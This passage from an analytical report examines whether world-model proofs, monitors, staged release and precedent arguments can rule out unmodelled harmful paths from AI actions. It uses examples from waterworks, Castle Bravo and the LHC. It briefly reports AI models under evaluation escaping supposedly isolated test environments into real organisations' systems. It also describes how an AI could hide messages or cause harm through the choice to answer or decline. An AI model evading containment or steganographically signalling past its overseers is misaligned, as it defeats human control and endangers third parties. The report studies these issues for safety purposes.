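Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, found that this explanation is false. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated how readily fast neutrons turn it into tritium, a fusion fuel. The estimate covered only one of the ways this can happen and was about a seventh of the modern value. But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory, Los Alamos, recalculated the explosion with modern programs, the lithium-7 reactions contributed little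 to the yield. The Livermore laboratory ran its own programs and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

The correction makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on testing, because one explosion refuted the prediction without revealing what was wrong with the model, and for decades people blamed the wrong omission. If Bates and Chadwick's guess is right, the fault was an error about something the model included, not a missing path.

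The test also harmed people, as fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours and gave about 665 islanders excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reject the common belief that the unexpected yield caused this. The designers had calculated a maximum yield as well as a most likely one, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within the maximum. The task force based its safety distances for people on maximum yields, and the head of its scientific group had insisted on allowing for more than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this precaution may have prevented immediate deaths.

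The wide margin on yield did not protect the islanders. At a briefing a few hours before the test, the planners discussed Rongelap, an inhabited atoll. They assumed an unfavourable wind at 10,000 feet and concluded that it was too slow to carry fallout that far. But most of the radioactive debris rose much higher, into the stratosphere, and the fallout on Rongelap came from the upper part of the cloud. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the atoll even at the predicted yield.

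### Tests inside a sealed environment

Trying a dangerous action in the real world could cause harm, so developers usually test AI systems in simulations or in computer environments cut off from the outside. If the isolation works, it also removes the paths from the system's actions to the rest of the world, so the test cannot reveal them. If the isolation fails, the test itself can cause harm.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, more than once in 2026, AI models under evaluation had reached the computer systems of real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be isolated, as Anadolu Agency reported in July and OpenAI described in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The evaluators had wrongly assumed that the models' actions had no path to systems outside the test.

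### Staged release and short horizons

One response is to widen the support gradually through a *staged release*, in which the operator uses the system on a small scale, checks the results and then expands. At the waterworks, the engineers could raise the eastern pumping rate in steps of 2 litres a second. Under the smoothness assumption, each step adds at most 2L to d. If the effect on the farm grows gradually, the engineers will notice it while it is small.

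But if the clay cracks suddenly at 50 litres, they will find out at 52, after the damage is done. Staged release works best for effects that grow steadily, appear quickly and can be reversed. When an effect appears slowly, each stage has to last longer than the delay, so if the water table takes two years to respond, ten stages take at least twenty years.

Starting small also makes effects harder to see. If the harm is proportional to the number of households on the new schedule, a pilot with 1 per cent of the town causes 1 per cent of the harm that a full rollout would, and the engineers need far more records to detect it.

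Proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest limiting time as well as scale. The verifier certifies the system for a short period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e equal to 0.001, this is 99 per cent for ten steps and 37 per cent for a thousand. A hundred periods of ten steps add up to the same thousand steps, so splitting them helps only through what people check between periods and what they can still undo. The value of e is also an assumption. Trials cannot establish it for actions outside the support, for the same reason they cannot establish L.

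A related proposal pairs the advanced system with a simple backup controller that engineers already trust. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring everything back to safety a couple of steps from now, rather than that the advanced system will stay safe indefinitely. If the proof fails, the backup takes over at once. This makes the verifier's task much easier and avoids long-range predictions. But the verifier relies on the model to judge what is recoverable. The backup may be able to restore the pressure from any state the verifier permits and still be unable to put water back under the farm.

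### Monitoring with a fallback

The same researchers propose *runtime monitoring*. While the system operates, a monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to the backup if they diverge.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the programme's main paper, sees a contradiction between claiming a guarantee for a system and needing to monitor it. He thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

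One can reply that the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. An engineer who has proved that a bridge can carry a given load still has reason to inspect it for rust, because the proof assumed sound steel. Another participant in the discussion argued that proofs about the components at least confine the remaining errors to mismatches between the model and the world, or between the specification and what people want.

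These replies answer the charge of contradiction, but they also concede much of Hatfield-Dodds's point. They make real-world safety depend on the monitor as well as the proof, and the proof does not cover how well the monitor detects omissions from the model, such as unmodelled causal paths.

A monitor is also unlikely to detect an unmodelled path. At the waterworks, it compares the reservoir level, pressure, chlorine and electricity bill with their predicted values. If the path to the farm affects none of these, the monitor will miss it, just as a trial that never recorded the well would. The first sign might be a rise in the town's demand for water after the farmer's well runs dry and the farm connects to the mains. Monitoring is much better at detecting errors in modelled quantities, such as a pump that delivers less than the model predicts.

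Even a gauge in the farm's well may warn too late. Suppose the farm's pump draws from 2 metres below the present water level, and the gauge stops the eastern pumps once the water has fallen 1.5 metres. Groundwater responds slowly, so the level falls another 0.6 metres after the pumps stop. The well runs dry even though the alarm was correct and the pumps stopped immediately. To prevent this, the gauge would have to stop the pumps by the time the water had fallen 1.4 metres. To work out that figure, the engineers need a model of how the ground responds to pumping, which is the path their world model leaves out.

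*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes detecting a problem from recovering from it. It cites an experiment in which a monitor used a learned model's prediction errors to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, and notes that the experiment does not show that the warnings came early enough for a recovery. For some actions, such as the Castle Bravo nuclear test, there is no fallback once the action has begun, so a warning based on prediction errors would come too late.

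The fallback can also be an action that the data doesn't cover. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots that becomes more cautious when its model's predictions start to fail. The filter improved safety in simulation and on real hardware, but the paper says that the method reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee. The supporting theorem assumes that deployment runs are statistically like the runs used to calibrate the filter. That can stop being true as soon as the filter intervenes, because the calibration runs may contain no recovery manoeuvres. At the waterworks, a sudden return to the old schedule after months on the new one would likewise be untested.

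Interventions can also spoil the data that a staged release is meant to collect. Suppose the monitor overrides the system's schedule and runs the old one, but the log records the proposed schedule. The farm's well stays full, and the engineers wrongly conclude that the proposed schedule is harmless. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore distinguishes the proposed action from the executed one. A model of the physical world has to learn from the executed action, or each successful intervention will make the dangerous action look safer.

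## Arguments from physical limits, natural precedents and conservative models

When an action lies outside the support, the operator has no trial to cite and needs an argument instead. The operator can't check unknown paths one by one, so the argument has to exclude them all at once. The operator might use a world model loose enough to allow for whatever it omits, derive the model from the laws of physics, which every path obeys, or cite similar events that have happened in nature many times without harm.

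### Models that allow for more than can happen

A *sound over-approximation* is a model whose permitted behaviours include everything the real system can do. Nora Ammann, a proponent of guaranteed safe AI, gives the example of a model whose only constraint on a system's temperature is that it stays below 50. The model is correct whether the real temperature is 12 or 31. She argues that a claim can be accurate without being exact, and that a safety proof needs only accuracy.

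Such models use *non-determinism*. They give a set of things that might happen next without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to prove the specification for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because an accurate model of a person might be impossible to interpret. At the waterworks, the engineers could model household demand as anything between half and twice the usual amount. A proof that the pressure stays above its minimum throughout that range wouldn't depend on a forecast of demand.

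This looseness can even cover causes that nobody listed. If an undiscovered leak lowers the pressure by 0.2 bar, and the model allows for an error of 0.5 bar in either direction, the proof still holds. But the leak affects a listed variable, whereas an unmodelled path runs from the action to something unlisted. The engineers can make the range for the pressure as wide as they like without learning anything about the water table under the farm.

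The formal definition of soundness has the same gap. Dalrymple and colleagues give it in a footnote, using a relation that links states of the real system to states of the model. Roughly, the model is sound if everything the real system can do next corresponds to something the model permits next. Many real states can correspond to a single model state. If the model contains only the reservoir level, pressure, chlorine and electricity bill, then "normal pressure, full well" and "normal pressure, dry well" are the same model state. The farm's well can therefore run dry while the system's behaviour stays within what the model permits.

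The engineers could add a variable for the rest of the world and let it take any value after any action. This model would be sound whatever paths exist, but the verifier could prove nothing about the rest of the world. To prove something, the engineers have to set a limit, d, on how far the action can shift this variable with M fixed, which gives the bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M) + d. Whether d is small enough is an empirical question that the trials could not settle for untested actions.

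With a looser model, the verifier can also prove less about the listed variables. Suppose the pressure is either low or normal, and the probability that it is low is x under the old schedule and x + 0.01 under the new one. The engineers know only that x lies between 0.01 and 0.03. If x is the same under both schedules, TV(M) is 0.01. But if the schedule might also affect x, the probability could be 0.01 under the old schedule and 0.04 under the new one, so the verifier can prove only that TV(M) is at most 0.03. If the engineers allowed x to be anything from 0 to 0.5, the bound would rise to 0.51. To get 0.01, the engineers have to assume that the schedule doesn't affect x by a route outside the model, which is the kind of assumption the loose model was supposed to replace.

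Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative. Ammann's best counterexample is a proposed check to guarantee that a virus cannot infect a human. It would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and, for each pair, model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not need to predict the course of an illness.

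The argument rests on two empirical premises: that a virus needs such a pair of proteins to enter a cell, and that any errors in the models of protein interaction are on the side of caution. If both are true, the argument covers every virus, including those nobody has imagined, but not every harm from a DNA sequence. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, had already mentioned that someone might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. A virus that killed wheat would pass the check too. Ammann's example therefore shows that a loose model can be used to prove something useful about a particular kind of harm, but people still have to choose which kinds to check for.

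Ammann herself recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood fields where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She thinks it suits electrical grids better than chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. The operator's claim that a new schedule changes almost nothing for anyone near the town is partly about what particular people do.

### Deriving the model from physics

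Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from Level 0, where there is no model, to Level 5. A Level 4 model has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. If those laws govern everything an AI's action can affect, a model that permits whatever they permit should include every effect, leaving no unmodelled causal path. This argument has four premises.

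| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| The known laws govern everything the action can affect | Empirical, with very strong evidence |
| The starting conditions lie within the range the model allows | Empirical, and different at every site |
| The model permits everything that the laws permit from those conditions | Mathematical, but very costly to prove |
| The specification mentions every harm that matters | A judgement about values, and partly empirical |

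The premise about the laws is well supported. Dalrymple and colleagues note that quantum gravity, where current theories are incomplete, appears irrelevant to present AI systems. They also propose that the specification forbid the system from entering conditions where the theories might fail. Their co-author Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson, cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover all ordinary human experience. The exceptions lie near black holes and neutron stars, in the early universe, and at energies above about 10¹¹ electronvolts, compared with fewer than ten for chemical bonds.

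Another participant in that discussion offered to bet that some everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. He also argued that physicists choose their approximations separately for each application, guided by experiments, and that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under high pressure. A third participant replied that an exact simulation on a hypothetical computer with unlimited power would give the right freezing point, and that physicists know why they can ignore effects such as the gravity between water molecules. The two claims about freezing are compatible, because the laws may well be complete even though nobody can derive from them, without further experiments, how water freezes.

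But complete laws rule out only paths that would need new physics, and the harmful paths in this report's examples needed none. Known forces are enough to make groundwater flow towards a pump, chlorine destroy ozone and a drug slow signals through heart muscle. Carroll's argument gives an operator good reason to stop worrying about unknown forces between the pump controller and the farm, but no reason to think that the engineers' four quantities include everything the known forces can do.

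The premise about starting conditions is harder to support, because the laws of physics don't determine whether there is a crack in the clay under the farm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would be insufficient, since whether a molecule is toxic to humans presumably depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. They propose to infer such facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. The argument from physics therefore still depends on the kind of evidence it seemed to make unnecessary, and is subject to that evidence's limits.

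Dickson argues that the data are out of reach for the threats that matter most. He cites a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published by Google scientists in 2024. The map covers about a millionth of the brain and takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same resolution would take up over a million petabytes. He makes a similar argument about computation. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may affect it for years.

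Ammann replies that these figures matter only to someone who wants exact predictions. With a non-deterministic model, the engineers can leave a starting condition open and prove the specification for every value it might have. This answers Dickson in some cases. If the engineers don't know how strong the clay is, they can allow for it cracking at any pumping rate above 40 litres a second, the highest they have tried. A rate of 60 will then fail verification, which is the right result, and they don't need to drill a borehole to get it. But this works only if they have thought to include the clay in the model.

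Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the complaint about complexity. They argue that in the most worrying scenarios an AI reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires it to predict the world well. If the danger is real, they conclude, a sufficiently accurate world model is possible. This argument has some force for deliberate harm, but the AI needs to predict only how its chosen plan will unfold, while a safety proof has to cover everything the plan might disturb. Accidental harm requires no accurate model at all, as when Midgley's team damaged the stratosphere without understanding it.

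Engineers usually manage with models that are good enough but have not been proved sound. Ammann mentions a robot that Google DeepMind trained to play table tennis in simulation. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. As she points out, nobody has certified how far the springs' behaviour can differ from that of real rubber. Nobody needed to, because a missed shot does little harm.

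### Guarantees for every possible world

Level 5 uses no world model. The verifier proves that the specification holds in all possible worlds, so the proof cannot fail because a model left something out. However, only narrow specifications can be proved this way. A limit of 40 litres a second on the schedule can hold in every possible world because it concerns only the system's output. The same is not true of a requirement that the farm's well stay full, since for any schedule there is a possible world in which it empties the well.

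Software engineers already prove facts about outputs. Dickson describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool for such proofs on part of the landing system of the Perseverance rover, which reached Mars in 2021. The tool checked that the design had no internal errors for any permitted input. It did not guarantee anything about the landing itself, or even rule out a faulty transistor stopping the computer.

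Ammann suggests a stronger guarantee of this sort against an AI that hides messages in its answers. The verifier would prove both that an answer meets the specification and that no other answer does. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information. This restriction needs no premise about the world, but one bit can be enough to cause harm. In the earlier example of the farmers' cooperative, there is a water shortage whenever the town and the cooperative pump from the same aquifer. Suppose the only valid schedule uses the eastern wells, and the town falls back on the western ones if the AI declines. An AI that knows the cooperative's plans can then cause a shortage every day by choosing whether to answer. The single valid answer could also drain the farm's well without anyone intending harm.

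A programmer in the same discussion gave a digital version of the problem. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet by sending a series of ordinary requests. The program's code is completely available, so it is feasible to prove that the program does what its author intended, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of every system it might reach and every way each one could break.

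### The collider and the cosmic rays

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) excludes harmful paths without listing them. This machine, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it began operating, some people feared that it might create something that would destroy the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole that swallowed the matter around it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Their argument needs three premises:

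1. Natural collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's have been far more numerous. This is empirical, and physicists have measured it.
2. Anything dangerous that an LHC collision could make would have been just as dangerous when a cosmic ray made it. This is partly empirical and partly theoretical.
3. The planets and stars that cosmic rays hit have survived. This is empirical, and astronomers can see it.

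The numbers are overwhelming. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's two main detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions each over their planned lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with enough energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete runs of the LHC. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through about a billion. For a channel that must not act even once, the rule of three required about 300 clean trials per deployed action, and the Earth alone supplies hundreds of times that. (Had the Earth been destroyed, nobody would be here to count, so the survival of distant stars is better evidence than our own.)

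The argument can cover mechanisms that nobody has imagined because none of its premises refers to a mechanism. If high-energy collisions led to disaster by any route that worked equally well for cosmic rays, stars would be missing. An earlier report for CERN, in 2003, used a different argument about black holes, which according to *The Black Hole Case* relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Most physicists accept that theory, but it rules out only one danger, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment had been sensitive enough to confirm it directly.

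### Slow products and dense stars

The premise that natural products are equally dangerous has a weak point. A cosmic ray hits a target that is standing still, so whatever it makes flies onward at enormous speed. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculate that making an object of mass M this way takes an energy of at least

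M² / 2m,

where m is the mass of a proton and all masses are in units of energy. For the heaviest object the LHC could make, this is about 10⁸ gigaelectronvolts, or more than 7,000 times the object's own mass. Such an object would cross the Earth at almost the speed of light and disappear into space. At the LHC, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so a product could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. The Earth might then have survived cosmic rays only because their products never stayed.

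Electric charge closes most of this gap, since matter slows charged particles. Giddings and Mangano find that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about half the LHC's maximum mass, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. But a neutral black hole would meet roughly one obstacle while passing through the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. If neutral black holes could be stable, which Giddings and Mangano think would contradict basic quantum principles, the survival of the Earth and the Sun would not be evidence that such black holes were harmless.

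For this case, Giddings and Mangano use white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes as well. In theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong at short distances, and the danger depends on how far this extra strength extends. Giddings and Mangano assume the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a star. If the extra strength ends within about 20 nanometres, a trapped black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do noticeable damage. If it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance.

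Neutron stars provide a further check, which could be avoided only if cosmic rays consisted mostly of heavy nuclei and the expected high-energy neutrinos were missing or interacted unusually weakly.

This repair is convincing for black holes, but it makes the argument less general. The version with dense stars relies on calculations of how the product slows down, how fast it grows and what it does to a star, whereas the original needed no theory of what a collision produces. Giddings and Mangano say that their bounds probably extend to other objects that would interact with matter about as readily. The bounds would not cover a product that nobody has imagined, if it were harmful only when slow and interacted with matter too weakly for a white dwarf to stop it. *The Black Hole Case* points out that even about black holes, Ellis and colleagues claimed considerably more than Giddings and Mangano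 had, writing that those from the LHC "present no conceivable danger".

Physicists can sometimes test whether a precedent is similar enough. Before an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), began work, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered whether it might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Cosmic rays include many iron nuclei, which have long been striking iron on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon. RHIC was going to collide gold, however, so the argument had to assume that iron collisions resemble gold ones, as Ellis and colleagues explain. It also had to assume how fast any strangelets would move. RHIC later collided copper, which is close to iron, and the same model described the particles produced from copper and from gold. The measured speeds supported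 the assumption about how strangelets would move. These results cover only particles that physicists could observe, and the argument extends them to strangelets, which nobody has seen.

### Which AI actions have a precedent

The same reasoning can work for some actions of an AI system. Suppose the new pump schedule would lower the water table by 10 centimetres, and well records show that dry summers have lowered it by a metre many times in the past century without lasting harm. This precedent covers anything that depends on the water table, including a wetland that no engineer has heard of, so it is better evidence than a trial of the schedule that recorded only the farm's well.

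The similarity still needs checking. The schedule would keep the water low for years rather than for one summer, and a marsh that recovers from one dry summer might not survive ten in a row. The precedent also covers only effects that pass through the water table. If the eastern pumps shake the ground or disturb the local power supply, those effects need separate precedents.

Many office tasks that AI systems do, such as sending reminders, booking deliveries and moving money between accounts, have been routine for people for decades. Each of these actions has millions of precedents, but the way they occur together may have none. Clerks at different banks make different decisions at different times, whereas a thousand copies of one AI system might all decide to withdraw money on the same morning. A bank that has handled withdrawals safely for a century can still fail if too many customers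 withdraw money at once.

Colliders and cosmic rays also differ from AI systems in that they don't choose their targets. The town has long records of frequent pumping from the eastern aquifer and from the western one, but these records don't cover a system that chooses between them each day according to what the cooperative is doing. Similarly, in the database example, other programs have sent each request many times, but perhaps never in the order that triggers the bug.

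Actions that are themselves new have the weakest support. Midgley could not have pointed to any natural process that had released large quantities of CFCs for millions of years, and the same will usually be true of a molecule or program that an AI system has just invented. At the waterworks, the operator could restrict the scheduler to schedules that the dispatchers have already run in similar weather. Those schedules would have good precedents, but the dispatchers could have used them without an AI system.

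## How much confidence such an argument can give

Even a schedule with decades of good precedents depends on an argument that may be mistaken. An operator who relies on that argument needs to know how likely a mistake is, and how likely harm would be if there were one.

### The risk that the argument adds

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let r be that probability, q the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and s the probability of the disaster if it does. The total risk is then

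r(1 − q) + sq.

Suppose a report on the pump schedule gives the risk of some disaster as one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-ten-thousand risk, the total risk is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the stated figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A better proof that cut the stated risk to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 1 per cent. The bound TV(W) ≤ TV(M) + d has a similar limitation, because better proofs about M do not change d.

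Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the report claims, but when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. In their main example s is one in a thousand, which raises a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. They apply the same reasoning to their own paper and conclude that a reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

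A more serious worry is that the formula might forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. The risks of the operator's old and new schedules are unlikely to cancel. Both schedules may have unmodelled paths, but the town has lived with the old one for years, while a planner picked the new one out of millions by a search that may favour schedules whose harms fall outside the model.

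### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look at error rates elsewhere for evidence about q. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers in a large database. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

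These figures make a one-in-a-billion chance of error look absurd, but they don't give a value of q for the waterworks. This is because a rounding error seldom reverses a conclusion, and a fatal flaw in a paper can go unnoticed.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. A missing causal path is a mistake of theory or model, while formal verification mostly helps with mistakes of calculation. Suppose the theory has a 99.99 per cent chance of being adequate, the model 99 per cent and the calculation 99.9 per cent. The chance of a flaw is then about 1.11 per cent, and a perfect proof checker would reduce it to 1.01 per cent.

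For theories and models, they offer historical cases instead of rates. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody then knew about. Their other main case is Castle Bravo, for which they give the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected. This error doesn't weaken their conclusion, and if anything it is another example of a careful argument with a false premise that almost everybody believed.

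In the safety case for the RHIC collider, small chances of error add up quickly. A key paper took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error. To keep the added risk below the paper's figure, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be less than one in a million.

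The safety argument was in fact flawed, because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety although nobody could have observed anything else. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Error rates are evidence about q, but s is a different quantity, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give it.

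Ord and colleagues' main remedy is to add independent arguments. Suppose a geologist argues that clay protects the farm, and a historian of the district argues that past dry summers did no lasting harm. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if one flaw in a hundred comes from a mistake that the two share, such as an old map that puts the farm in the wrong valley, the chance that both fail is at least one in 100,000. Ord and colleagues cite Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes as an example of arguments layered in this way. They also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a second team try to show that the danger is real.

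### An allowance for error at each step

In a very simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the chance that the model is wrong at each of n steps is at most e, so the confidence that it is right at every step is at least (1 − e)ⁿ. Over a million steps, even an e of one in a million guarantees only about 37 per cent confidence. Guaranteeing 99 per cent requires an e of about one in 100 million.

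The formula works if the chance of an error at each step, *given that none has happened so far*, is at most e. If the model is instead certain to fail on exactly one of the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely, then each day's chance of an error, judged at the start, is one in a thousand. The formula puts the chance of getting through all 1,000 days without an error at 0.37, but the true chance is zero.

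Missing paths usually distort the figure in the opposite direction. A model that leaves out the groundwater leaves it out every day. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an omission, and no other source of error, the model has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right throughout, however many days pass. Multiplying the daily figures would again give 0.37 after 1,000 days. For omissions, it therefore makes more sense to ask for a single probability that the model lacks an important path than for a rate per step. That probability is Ord and colleagues' q.

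It is unclear where either number could come from. Clean trials can put an upper limit on e only for recorded effects within the support, and a limit of one in 100 million takes about 300 million clean trials.

The operator could also look at the record of similar models. Suppose 100 other waterworks had used such models for decades and none had ever found a harmful omission. If those towns were a fair sample and every harmful omission would have come to light, up to 3 per cent of such models could still have one. That limit is useful for an ordinary engineering decision, but it is far above one in a million. Justifying a smaller figure requires an argument that this particular model is unlikely to omit anything important, and that argument has its own chance of being flawed.

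### Paths that nobody has thought of

Engineers who argue that no unmodelled path exists usually list the possible ones, such as groundwater, vibration and the local power supply, and rule them out one at a time. This works only if the list is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the difficulty to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that besides the hypotheses we know there are probably a thousand others that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". The physicist Pierre Duhem contrasted physics with geometry, where disproving one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. Refuting the theory that light consists of particles doesn't prove that it consists of waves, because it might be something else.

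In a 2006 book, the philosopher Kyle Stanford developed this point into an argument from history. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when the evidence of the day supported another theory just as well, but nobody had thought of the other one yet. Later scientists did think of it and adopted it. Stanford infers that today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too.

The history of CFCs fits this pattern, since more than forty years passed before anyone proposed that they destroy ozone.

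Engineers are worse off than Stanford's scientists in one respect, because an unmodelled path doesn't have to explain anything. A rival theory has to explain everything that the accepted theory explains, which is hard, and this is some reason to expect few rivals. Several unmodelled paths can exist at once alongside a model that is right about reservoir, pressure, chlorine and power. But engineers are better off in that some of what a waterworks does is close to everyday, and Stanford grants that people can often think of all the relevant alternatives in everyday matters. Engineers have dealt with leaking pipes for a very long time, so the argument from history has much less force there than it has for a newly invented molecule.

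### What an unsuccessful search shows

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) defend a more hopeful conclusion in *The No Alternatives Argument*. If scientists have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, this is some evidence that few alternatives exist, and therefore that the theory is right about past and future observations. Their proof uses mostly mild assumptions, such as that having more alternatives never makes it harder to find one. The result holds even for someone who suspects, but is not certain, that there are infinitely many alternatives.

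The theorem extends easily to unmodelled paths. A search is more likely to find no path if none exists, so finding none raises the probability of the no-path premise. It is hard to say by how much because, as Dawid and colleagues acknowledge, an unsuccessful search is also evidence that the problem was too hard for the people searching.

Suppose the engineers think a harmful path is as likely to exist as not. They also think the site is equally likely to be easy to search, in which case they would find an existing path 90 per cent of the time, or hard, in which case they would find it 10 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the probability that no path exists rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and the probability that the site is hard rises from 50 to 63 per cent. If they had started with only a 10 per cent probability that no path exists, it would rise to 18 per cent, while the probability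 that the site is hard would rise from 50 to 83 per cent.

Like the theorem, this example assumes that the difficulty of the search is independent of whether there is anything to find. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, draws attention to that assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem. The assumption is doubtful at the waterworks, because an aquifer full of cracks offers more paths and is also harder to survey. In the extreme case, where harmful paths exist only at sites that are hard to survey, the same search would raise the probability of absence from 50 to just 53 per cent.

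Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula for the general case. Let a be the probability that something is absent before anyone looks, and f the chance that the search would have found it if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of absence is

1 / (1 + (1 − f)(1/a − 1)).

| Absent before the search (a) | Search would have found it (f) | Absent after the search |
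|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

A doubt as small as one in a million thus takes both an excellent search and strong grounds for confidence beforehand.

Engineers could estimate f by deleting known paths from copies of old models, giving the copies to a team that hasn't seen the originals, and measuring what fraction of the deletions the team finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, f is about 0.9 for paths like those. But somebody already knew about all of these paths, so the estimate is probably too high for the kind that worries Stanford. If a search of the real model finds a missing path, adding it improves the model, but the discovery is also a sign that models built this way leave things out.

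Dellsén argues that a scientific theory's chance of having an undiscovered rival depends on how long scientists have accepted it and how their community works. The chance of an unmodelled path seems to depend on similar things. Farmers, inspectors and rival engineers have had decades to notice what the dispatchers' usual schedules do to the district, but nobody has had time to notice the effects of a schedule a planner produced this morning.

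The starting probability a is harder to justify. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar theories in the same field, and *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* defends the argument by claiming that a field's success makes the necessary priors plausible. Bridge building has such a record. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The record for drugs that improve a surrogate is much less reassuring.

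van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it cannot persuade anyone who denies that a theory can gain support without empirical tests. This objection matters less to the engineers, who can also run empirical tests by drilling boreholes.

### Recording the premise in a safety case

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a developer may have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. An operator can use a safety case to record a premise that nobody has tested. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method that requires an argument close to a deductive proof, then a systematic search for reasons it might fail, called *defeaters*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024)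 describes the main parts of a safety case. Claims assert properties of the system, evidence supports them, arguments connect the two, and *side claims* state the assumptions that an argument needs. The no-path premise would be a side claim, attached to the step from "the modelled quantities barely change" to "the town barely changes".

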